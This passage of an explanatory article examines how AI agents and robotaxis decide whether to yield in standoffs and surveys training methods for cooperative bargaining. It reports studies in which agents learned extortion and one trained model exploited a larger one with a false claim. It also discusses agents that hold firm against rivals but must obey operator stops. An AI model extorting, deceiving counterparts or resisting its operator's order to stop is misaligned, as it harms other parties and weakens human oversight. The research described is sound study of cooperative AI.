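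The trial is better evidence about released models in a friendly market than about agents trained to win. Every agent was a version of Claude, and Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Companies that deploy agents against one another will face different incentives.

### What each operator gains from firmness

An operator benefits from making its agent firmer when others yield to it. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, but now has no problem with it. Faster trips can attract customers, while other people bear much of the burden of making room for the car.

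The advantage shrinks when competitors do the same. In the office market, a stronger model raised a seller's price by $2.68 and lowered a buyer's by $2.45. If both sides upgrade and these effects add up, the price rises by only 23 cents.

In chicken, everyone can end up worse off. If two rival companies both adopt the policy that was best for a single car on the bridge, both cars drive on and neither crosses. Hutter's principals faced a milder version of this problem, since their best choice of learner left them barely better off than naive learning would have.

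A large operator has some reason to make its cars yield, because they also meet one another. If all other drivers yield to its cars, then under Hutter's payoffs a fleet that never yields scores higher than a fleet that always swerves only when fewer than one in seven of its cars' encounters are with each other. The operator can avoid this limit by giving its own cars a rule for which goes first, but that wouldn't help when they meet a rival's cars. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all have self-driving cars on the road, so a rule shared across companies would matter more as their fleets grow.

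### When someone else pays for the crash

The payoffs in chicken usually go only to the two drivers, but on a road other people can be harmed too. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane can endanger construction workers who had no part in its decision. Its passengers depend on a policy they didn't choose. If it stops, the traffic jam around it can delay an ambulance.

Suppose that each crash costs a bystander 60 points, in addition to the 30 that each driver loses. If the operator doesn't pay for the bystander's loss, never yielding still benefits it as long as fewer than a quarter of opponents never yield. If it has to pay the full 60 points, the threshold becomes

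10/(10 + 30 + 60) = 10%.

If the operators of the two cars split the cost, the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. So an operator has less reason to choose a firm policy when it pays for more of the harm. Traffic fines could have a similar effect, but when Bindley's article appeared, police in California couldn't ticket a driverless car. A new law was about to change that.

Tests against cooperative partners miss these losses because the partners prevent them. When the Waymo tried to pass the police on the freeway, officers blocked it with several patrol cars, and Police1 reports that it then stayed back with the other traffic. A collision count would not show that officers had to intervene. Likewise, a bully car tested against cautious cars on the one-lane bridge would finish quickly and never crash.

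A better test would also count how often the other side had to brake, back off or step out of the way, and would include people who take risks. In the experiment by Soni and Fox, the person on board made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. In all three, the volunteers said they had deliberately tested whether that person would react, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. A trial with only polite pedestrians might have recorded no emergency stops.

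NHTSA is investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026. A collision report alone doesn't show whether the car detected the child in time but didn't yield, detected the child too late, or could not have avoided the collision. An investigation has to separate these cases, because not every injury comes from a standoff.

### Holding firm against rivals and stopping for the operator

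An agent that holds its position against a competitor still has to stop when its operator tells it to. Yielding to a rival's demand and obeying an operator's order can both lower the agent's immediate score, so an agent trained only on that score has no built-in reason to treat them differently.

The design of the vehicle in Soni and Fox's experiment avoids this problem. The software that plays chicken can only set the speed to full or half. The person on board must hold down a switch, and releasing it cuts power to the motors. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the software's calculations or strategy. A company could build a similar stop into a bargaining agent by giving the operator control over the agent's ability to sign contracts.

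Anthropic's trial had no such control during trading, because the agents couldn't consult the people they represented. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world. Neither this trial nor the driving experiments by Soni and Fox and by Cooper and colleagues tested whether an agent that holds firm against rivals will obey its operator's order to yield.

Waymo's latest recall concerns the related difficulty of obeying people who have authority on the road but don't operate the car. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't really a police officer. The same question arises in negotiation, where rivals will pose as an agent's operator if doing so can make it concede.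 The agent has to verify who gave the order. When there is doubt, the safest response may be different for a moving car than for a contract that can wait.

Obedience also fails when the human is wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Obeying an order to stop without question is usually safer than obeying permission to go, so a developer can reasonably require more evidence before the car acts on permission to go.

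An operator that can call off its agent may also weaken the agent's bargaining position, because it gives up the advantage Schelling saw in being unreachable. A rival that knows the operator can order a retreat can hold out and complain to the operator. A company that wants the toughest possible negotiator therefore has a reason to make itself hard to reach, which is dangerous if the agent is heading for a crash. The company could reduce this conflict by keeping a private way to stop the agent while refusing to discuss individual deals with the other side.

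## Training choices that make an agent willing to back down

A developer can influence how readily an agent yields by choosing its training partners and reward, keeping its play close to that of humans, or giving it a way to make agreements. Most of these choices have a drawback, because rivals can often take advantage of an agent that backs down. The evidence comes mostly from the prisoner's dilemma and games about dividing goods. In those games, a player can punish a greedy opponent and protect itself with the same move, but in chicken, punishing the opponent means crashing, which also hurts the player.

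### Who the agent trains with

An agent that plays a single round with each partner, with no prior knowledge of them, can only respond to the average partner. Over more rounds, it can learn how its partner plays and adjust. The table gives an agent's total score over ten rounds under Hutter's payoffs.

| Agent's policy | Partner always swerves | Partner never yields |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 400 | −300 |
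| Goes straight once, then swerves if the partner didn't | 400 | −30 |
| Always swerves | 300 | 0 |

The agent that backs down after one crash does as well as the never-yielder against partners that swerve, and 270 points better against partners that don't. Unless more than 77% of partners never yield, it also beats an agent that always swerves. So an agent that remembers earlier rounds gains by learning to back down even if only a few partners never yield. But if only 1% of partners never yield, backing down adds just 2.7 points to an average total of about 393, and that difference may be too small to affect what the agent learns. A developer can increase the difference by including more unyielding partners in training than the agent is likely to meet later.

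The drawback is that a rival can learn to wait for the agent to back down. If the agent does so after one crash, the rival loses 30 points in the first round, then earns 40 in each of the other nine.

Partners that are also learning have a more complicated effect. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. A naive learner updates its policy after each batch of games. A "learning-aware" agent sees several games in a row against the same partner, so it can observe how its own play changes what the partner learns.

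Against naive learners, the learning-aware agents became extortionate, cooperating just enough to teach the naive learners to cooperate more than they did. When two of these extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained in a mixed pool of naive and learning-aware partners also learned to cooperate with one another, but learning-aware agents that trained only with their own kind kept defecting against each other.

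Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent needs to train with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. With naive learners, it can earn more by steering them than by always defecting. Other learning-aware agents resist this steering, which makes extortion less profitable than cooperation. Without naive learners, an agent never sees a partner learn in response to its behaviour, so it doesn't learn that influencing others is worthwhile. The researchers think this also explains why M-FOS did well against itself after Lu and colleagues gradually replaced its naive training partners with copies of itself.

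Researchers found that two agents using LOLA, the early shaping method, cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both scored poorly. Hutter's drivers also did worse when they looked too far ahead.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that cooperated with each other without any special mechanism for shaping. Each agent was a small neural network that could remember all 100 rounds of a game. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which type of partner it faced. The agents learned to identify a partner from its moves and adapt within the game.

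Without the fixed strategies in training, the agents had no reason to learn to adapt, and they ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when the researchers told them who their partner was, because they no longer had to work it out.

The ability to adapt also made the agents exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new agent against it. With one training method, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 1.25 points a round, compared with 1 point for full cooperation. Pairs of extortioners trained with that method began to cooperate when they met, but some later fell back into defection.

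A developer who copied this recipe for chicken would need to change the pool by adding partners that never yield. Each fixed partner has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the previous round, all drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all five are below 10% is one in 100,000, so almost none of these partners would resemble a driver that never yields.

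Extortion may not lead to cooperation in chicken either, because an agent can extort its partner there by never yielding. Naive partners would then teach the agent the policy the developer wants to avoid, and when two such agents met, one might learn to give way to the other instead of both learning to swerve. Neither team tested chicken, and their experiments are good evidence that varied partners teach an agent to adapt but weaker evidence that the result would be fair.

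Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the partners' scores as well as the agent's own in tests with unfamiliar partners, such as those in Melting Pot. If the agent scores well and its partners score badly, it may be earning its points by making them yield.

### What the reward counts

A reward can include the opponent's payoff as well as the agent's own. The table shows how this changes the two choices in Hutter's game. The last reward in the table subtracts the gap between the two payoffs, so it penalises unequal results whichever side is ahead.

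| Reward | Against a driver who goes straight | Against a driver who swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Swerve 0, straight −30 | Swerve 30, straight 40 |
| Sum of both payoffs | Swerve 40, straight −60 | Swerve 60, straight 40 |
| Own payoff minus the opponent's | Swerve −40, straight 0 | Swerve 0, straight 40 |
| Own payoff minus the gap | Swerve −40, straight −30 | Swerve 30, straight 0 |

An agent rewarded for the joint payoff always swerves. An agent rewarded for its lead over the opponent always goes straight because a crash counts as a tie, just as it does when the agent is rewarded for victories. Even a large crash penalty doesn't change this, since both drivers lose the same amount.

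The opponent's payoff doesn't need full weight to have this effect. Suppose the reward is the agent's own payoff plus w times the opponent's. If the opponent goes straight, the agent swerves only when w is above −3/7. If the opponent swerves, the agent swerves only when w is above 1/3. Between these values, the agent plays ordinary chicken. A developer who adds a small reward for beating the opponent may therefore see no change until w falls below −3/7, when the agent stops yielding altogether.

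Aversion to inequality has a similar threshold. If the gap between the players' payoffs counts for less than a quarter of its full weight, the agent still plays ordinary chicken. Between a quarter and three-quarters, it always swerves. Above three-quarters, it copies its opponent, so it would rather crash than let an opponent that refuses to swerve get ahead. A developer who wants fair results without crashes could penalise the agent only for being ahead, but that agent would always swerve if the penalty were large enough.

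*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) compares rewarding a model for its own payoff with rewarding it for the joint payoff. In one of the paper's games, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand that helps determine who values the coins more. The players exchange a message, then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to their request.

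Both players do best when they are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each player has the higher value half the time, so each earns 50 points a round on average. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth an average of 27.5 points.

Models rewarded for their own payoff learned to reveal their hands honestly but still claim all the coins. Models became similarly greedy in all three games the researchers used and across several model families, even though some had started out more cooperative. The table gives the average coin game scores for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

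| Training method | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (the greedy agent) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The joint-payoff model did almost perfectly when it played a copy of itself, but the greedy agent got nearly three times as much as it did when the two played each other. A company could safely use a joint reward among its own agents, which have nothing to gain from exploiting one another, but an agent that deals with outsiders needs some protection from exploitation.

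### Rewarding an agent for reciprocity

Advantage Alignment provides that protection by changing how much the other player's payoff counts. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. For each action, the method reinforces

own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × other player's advantage,

where β sets the strength of the effect and older rounds count for less. In effect, the weight w from the previous calculation rises and falls with the agent's recent results, and turns negative after bad ones.

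In the coin game, the resulting models cooperated with copies of themselves and lost only a little to greedy agents. They also took slightly more than their share from models that always cooperated, scoring 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1.

Piche and colleagues then tested how well fixed models resisted exploitation by an opponent trained against them. They trained a small model to maximise its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against a fixed model trained with Advantage Alignment, the small model learned to cooperate, because acting greedily no longer increased its payoff.

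The training wasn't fully reliable. Two of eight runs with Qwen ended in greedy behaviour. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for Olmo. In another of the games, cooperation depended on practice against older versions of the agent. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, though the finished model doesn't. A company has that access when it trains two of its own agents, but not when it trains against a competitor's.

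None of the three games includes a crash. If a greedy player claims all ten coins, the other player gets the most by claiming all ten as well, so it loses nothing by retaliating. But under Hutter's payoffs, a player who retaliates against a driver who goes straight loses 30 points.

The formula shows when Advantage Alignment would encourage this anyway. Suppose the agent expected 30 points last round but got 0 because it yielded, so its recent advantage is −30 and w is −30β. Counting only the current round, training favours a crash over yielding once w falls below −3/7, which happens if β is above 1/70. The threat of retaliation might teach an opponent to swerve, but if both agents have the same training and have just had a bad round, each has a reason to go straight. A developer would have to test the method in chicken before relying on it there.

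### Staying close to human play

Self-play can teach an agent conventions that people don't share. Suppose two copies of an agent learn that the driver from the east always goes first, while people let the driver from the west go first. When the agent comes from the east, both drivers expect to go first, and they crash. When it comes from the west, both swerve. If the two directions are equally common, each driver averages 0 under Hutter's payoffs, compared with 20 if they shared either rule.

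This problem arose in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained without human data on the version of the game that doesn't allow messages. Self-play worked extremely well in a two-player variant, where one side's gain is the other's loss and an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. In the full game, the agent learned a way of playing that didn't fit with that of agents trained on human games. The full game has more players and, like chicken, many equilibria, so an agent can learn one that nobody else uses.

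The group's 2022 paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for straying from human behaviour. The researchers first trained a model to predict people's moves. The agent then chose its own moves with probabilities proportional to

human probability of the move × exp(expected score / λ).

The larger λ is, the closer the agent stays to human play and the less it pursues a higher score. Suppose people go straight 20% of the time and the agent expects its opponent to do so 10% of the time. Going straight then earns 33 points on average, and swerving earns 27. The agent goes straight 31% of the time if λ is 10 and 99% of the time if λ is 1.

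The same rule affects how well an agent yields. Against an opponent certain to go straight, the agent crashes only 1% of the time when λ is 10. When λ is 100, it crashes 16% of the time because it stays too close to its model of ordinary human play. A better model that predicts how people respond to an opponent who won't swerve would reduce this problem.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two agents trained in this way had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero combined a similar method with a language model that negotiated in writing, and it scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. These results show that the agents played well with people, but not how often they backed down from a standoff. An agent that follows human habits also inherits their weaknesses, so a rival who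 knows how to pressure people can try the same tactics on it.

Later work suggests that human-like behaviour at the start of training isn't enough. Piche and colleagues trained language models that had already learned from human text, but the ones that cooperated at first still became greedy when the reward favoured it. One of the training methods Weis and colleagues used has a formula much like the one for Diplomacy, except that it keeps the agent close to a model of the agents' own earlier play. That can make training steadier, but it doesn't teach the agent what people do.

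### Agreements that bind both sides

Binding agreements can free two agents from having to rely on each other's habits. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to make such agreements. Each agent proposes its next action, sees the other's proposal, and decides whether to commit. If both commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each chooses freely.

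In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, whereas agents trained separately without agreements learned to defect. During training, the method also penalizes joint proposals that would leave either side worse off than having no agreement.

Longer agreements let agents take turns. In another game, when one agent gives way to the other, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Any other pair of moves earns nothing. No single round can benefit both, but the agents learned to commit to alternating, which earns each an average of half a point a round. Taking turns could also settle a repeated game of chicken, though under Hutter's payoffs it earns each driver an average of only 20 points a round, compared with 30 if both commit to swerving.

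An agent with this training can protect itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If its partner proposes to defect while the agent cooperates, the agent refuses the agreement and defects too. In chicken, an agent that refuses such an agreement still has to yield or crash if the other driver then goes straight.

A driver in chicken may also refuse an agreement because it expects to win without one. A driver who expects to win 80% of standoffs and yield in the rest expects 32 points on average, more than the 30 it would get if both agreed to swerve. If both drivers believe this, neither will sign, although they can't both be right. Zhu and colleagues didn't test chicken, and their method depends on an environment that enforces every agreement. Real agents would need another way to enforce agreements, such as a contract or a payment held by a third party.

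Agents can also fail to cooperate because they follow different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) examined this by training agents to cooperate in bargaining games with several good outcomes, where the players preferred different ones. For example, one agent might aim for the largest total payoff and another for equal payoffs. Each can cooperate well with a copy of itself and punish partners that break its rule. When the two play each other, each can mistake the other's standard of fairness for cheating.

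Their remedy was a "norm-adaptive" policy, which can follow more than one idea of fairness and switch to one that the other player accepts. These policies cooperated significantly more often. But an agent that accepts a wider range of norms is also easier to exploit, and the researchers couldn't remove this trade-off.

Suppose an agent considers an even split of 100 points fair but will accept 40 from a partner with a different norm. It gains 40 points from each deal that would otherwise have failed, but loses 10 whenever a partner that would have accepted an even split pretends to have the different norm. Accepting 40 is therefore worthwhile if there are fewer than four pretenders for every partner that actually has that norm.

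### Why a cheaper crash can backfire

A developer could also leave the agent's firmness alone and reduce the damage from crashes, but this can make everyone worse off. If each driver in Hutter's game lost 10 points in a crash instead of 30, each would go straight half the time in the random equilibrium instead of a quarter of the time. Crashes would become four times as common, and the average score would fall from 22.5 to 15.

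A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this. It is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however the parties would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a general definition, in which the change turns any pair of strategies into one that leaves each player at least as well off.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) work through a version of chicken in which the two players first sign a contract. Each player then privately writes "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together. The contract determines which actions and payments follow from those choices.

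| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra points come from an option called "concede", which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. The second player would never normally choose it, because swerving always earns more points. Under the contract, the second player concedes and the first gives it points in compensation, for example 3 if the first wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve". If both wrote "dare", the contract makes them both dare, and so crash, with a probability of 5/12, and both swerve otherwise.

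Under the contract, each payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. With or without it, daring is the better choice if the other player dares less than one time in six. Players who were stubborn before should be just as stubborn now, but neither does worse in any of the four outcomes. They can therefore accept the contract without agreeing on who would have won.

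This contract only works if there is something to gain, and Hutter's version of chicken has no suitable option. Mutual swerving already produces the highest total, so each driver's 30 points for it must stay the same. Any change to the payoffs by rescaling that keeps 30 fixed lowers either the winner's 40 points or the loser's 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that insurance-like contracts with an outside party make improvements possible in almost every two-player game where the payoffs don't always add up to the same total. In randomly generated games, the payments and other additions they studied made improvements larger and more common than earlier methods did.

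This approach also assumes that people or agents will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. A trained agent might instead react to the wording of the contract, or carry on with a habit it learned under other payoffs.

### Surrogate goals

If an agent bargains on a principal's behalf, the principal can make a failure less harmful without changing the agent's incentives. Suppose a crash in Hutter's game now loses each principal 10 points instead of 30, but both principals train their agents to act as if the loss were still 30. In the random equilibrium, the agents still go straight a quarter of the time, and the principals' average score rises from 22.5 to 23.75.

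But each principal has a reason to cheat, because one that secretly sends an agent that always goes straight would average 27.5 points. Each side therefore needs some way to check how the other's agent treats a crash.

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves a local market. The business's owner tells his agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of the rival's own money as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the owner loses nothing.

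An agent with a surrogate goal has to give in to threats to burn money as often as it gives in to threats to the business. If it ignored the threat to burn money, the rival would go back to threatening the business. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't make an agent firmer or softer. It also gives the rival no reason to prefer the harmless threat to burn money, so the owner might want the agent to resist threats to the business slightly more.

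The researchers used GPT-4 to generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. This gave them 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared four ways to make a language model respond to both alike:

- A prompt explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats.
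- A three-step program asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the program used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The three-step program runs each step in a separate conversation, so the input to the model that makes the decision doesn't show that the original threat was harmless. If it did, the model might be less likely to give in.

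Oesterheld and colleagues found that fine-tuning and one of the three-step programs worked about equally well, and both were much better than the prompt. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The prompt and fine-tuning sometimes had strong unwanted effects, depending on the model and the test.

In the tests, some models almost never gave in to threats, which would have made it trivial to treat both kinds of threat alike. Others often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. So the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied and sensible responses. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and none of the tests involved a rival deciding which threat to make. The results show that a developer can train the required response, but not that a rival would believe in it.

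### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, has a 2026 agenda for studying whether models might rule out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. In one of its examples, which resembles Schelling's crossed letters, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before they discover that the demands conflict.

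The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models fail to consider such improvements when they are relevant, or endorse commitments that would prevent them. It wants to share the results with safety teams at AI companies, and also plans to list common ways of losing the option to make these improvements. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, but this could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach anyone. The group suggests a narrow exception for that case, although any exception needs careful checking because a system could misuse it.

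The agenda describes planned work, so it gives no failure rates for current models. In the group's informal experience, models reason poorly about these improvements even when given a lot of explanation. The agenda also warns that clear failures may appear in only a small share of tests, that results may not carry over to later systems, and that an intervention could delay useful commitments.

One objection is that principals may demand more if they know that failed bargaining will do less harm. Suppose two programs agree to replace any crash in Hutter's game with a score of 0 for each driver. Going straight would then never score less than swerving. Principals who knew this might both choose programs that always go straight, and each would score 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if the arrangement doesn't encourage higher demands, but it hasn't settled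 how to define or verify that condition.

The order of decisions also matters. A principal who fixes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal can set them high because it knows it won't suffer from the threats. It has less room to raise them if it adopts the goal first and then leaves the bargaining to an agent that really has that goal. The two sides may also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. The group cites conditions under which agents would choose the same improvement, but these depend on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify.

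### Comparing the choices

| Training choice | Effect on yielding | Exposure to exploitation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied partners, including some that never yield | The agent learns to back down after testing a partner | High if rivals know it will back down | Good for adaptation in the prisoner's dilemma; only calculations for chicken |
| Reward for joint payoff | Always yields | High | Moderate, from language models dividing goods |
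| Reward for relative payoff | Stops yielding once the opponent's loss counts enough | Low, but crashes become acceptable | Calculations, with some support from human experiments |
| Penalty for unequal results | Yields to everyone at moderate weights; copies the opponent at high ones | High at moderate weights, lower at high ones | Calculations only |
| Advantage Alignment | Should yield more after good treatment and less after bad | Low in the games tested | Moderate, but some runs failed and none involved a crash |
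| Staying close to human play | Yields in roughly the situations where people do | Similar to that of people | Strong in Diplomacy, indirect for chicken |
| Binding agreements | Both yield if both sign | Low where refusing is safe, higher in chicken | Moderate in small games with guaranteed enforcement |
| Norm-adaptive policies | Accepts several ideas of fairness | Rises with the range of norms accepted | Moderate in small bargaining games |
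| Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals | Little or no change, but failures do less harm | Unchanged if both sides keep to the arrangement | Strong theory under its assumptions; early tests on older language models |
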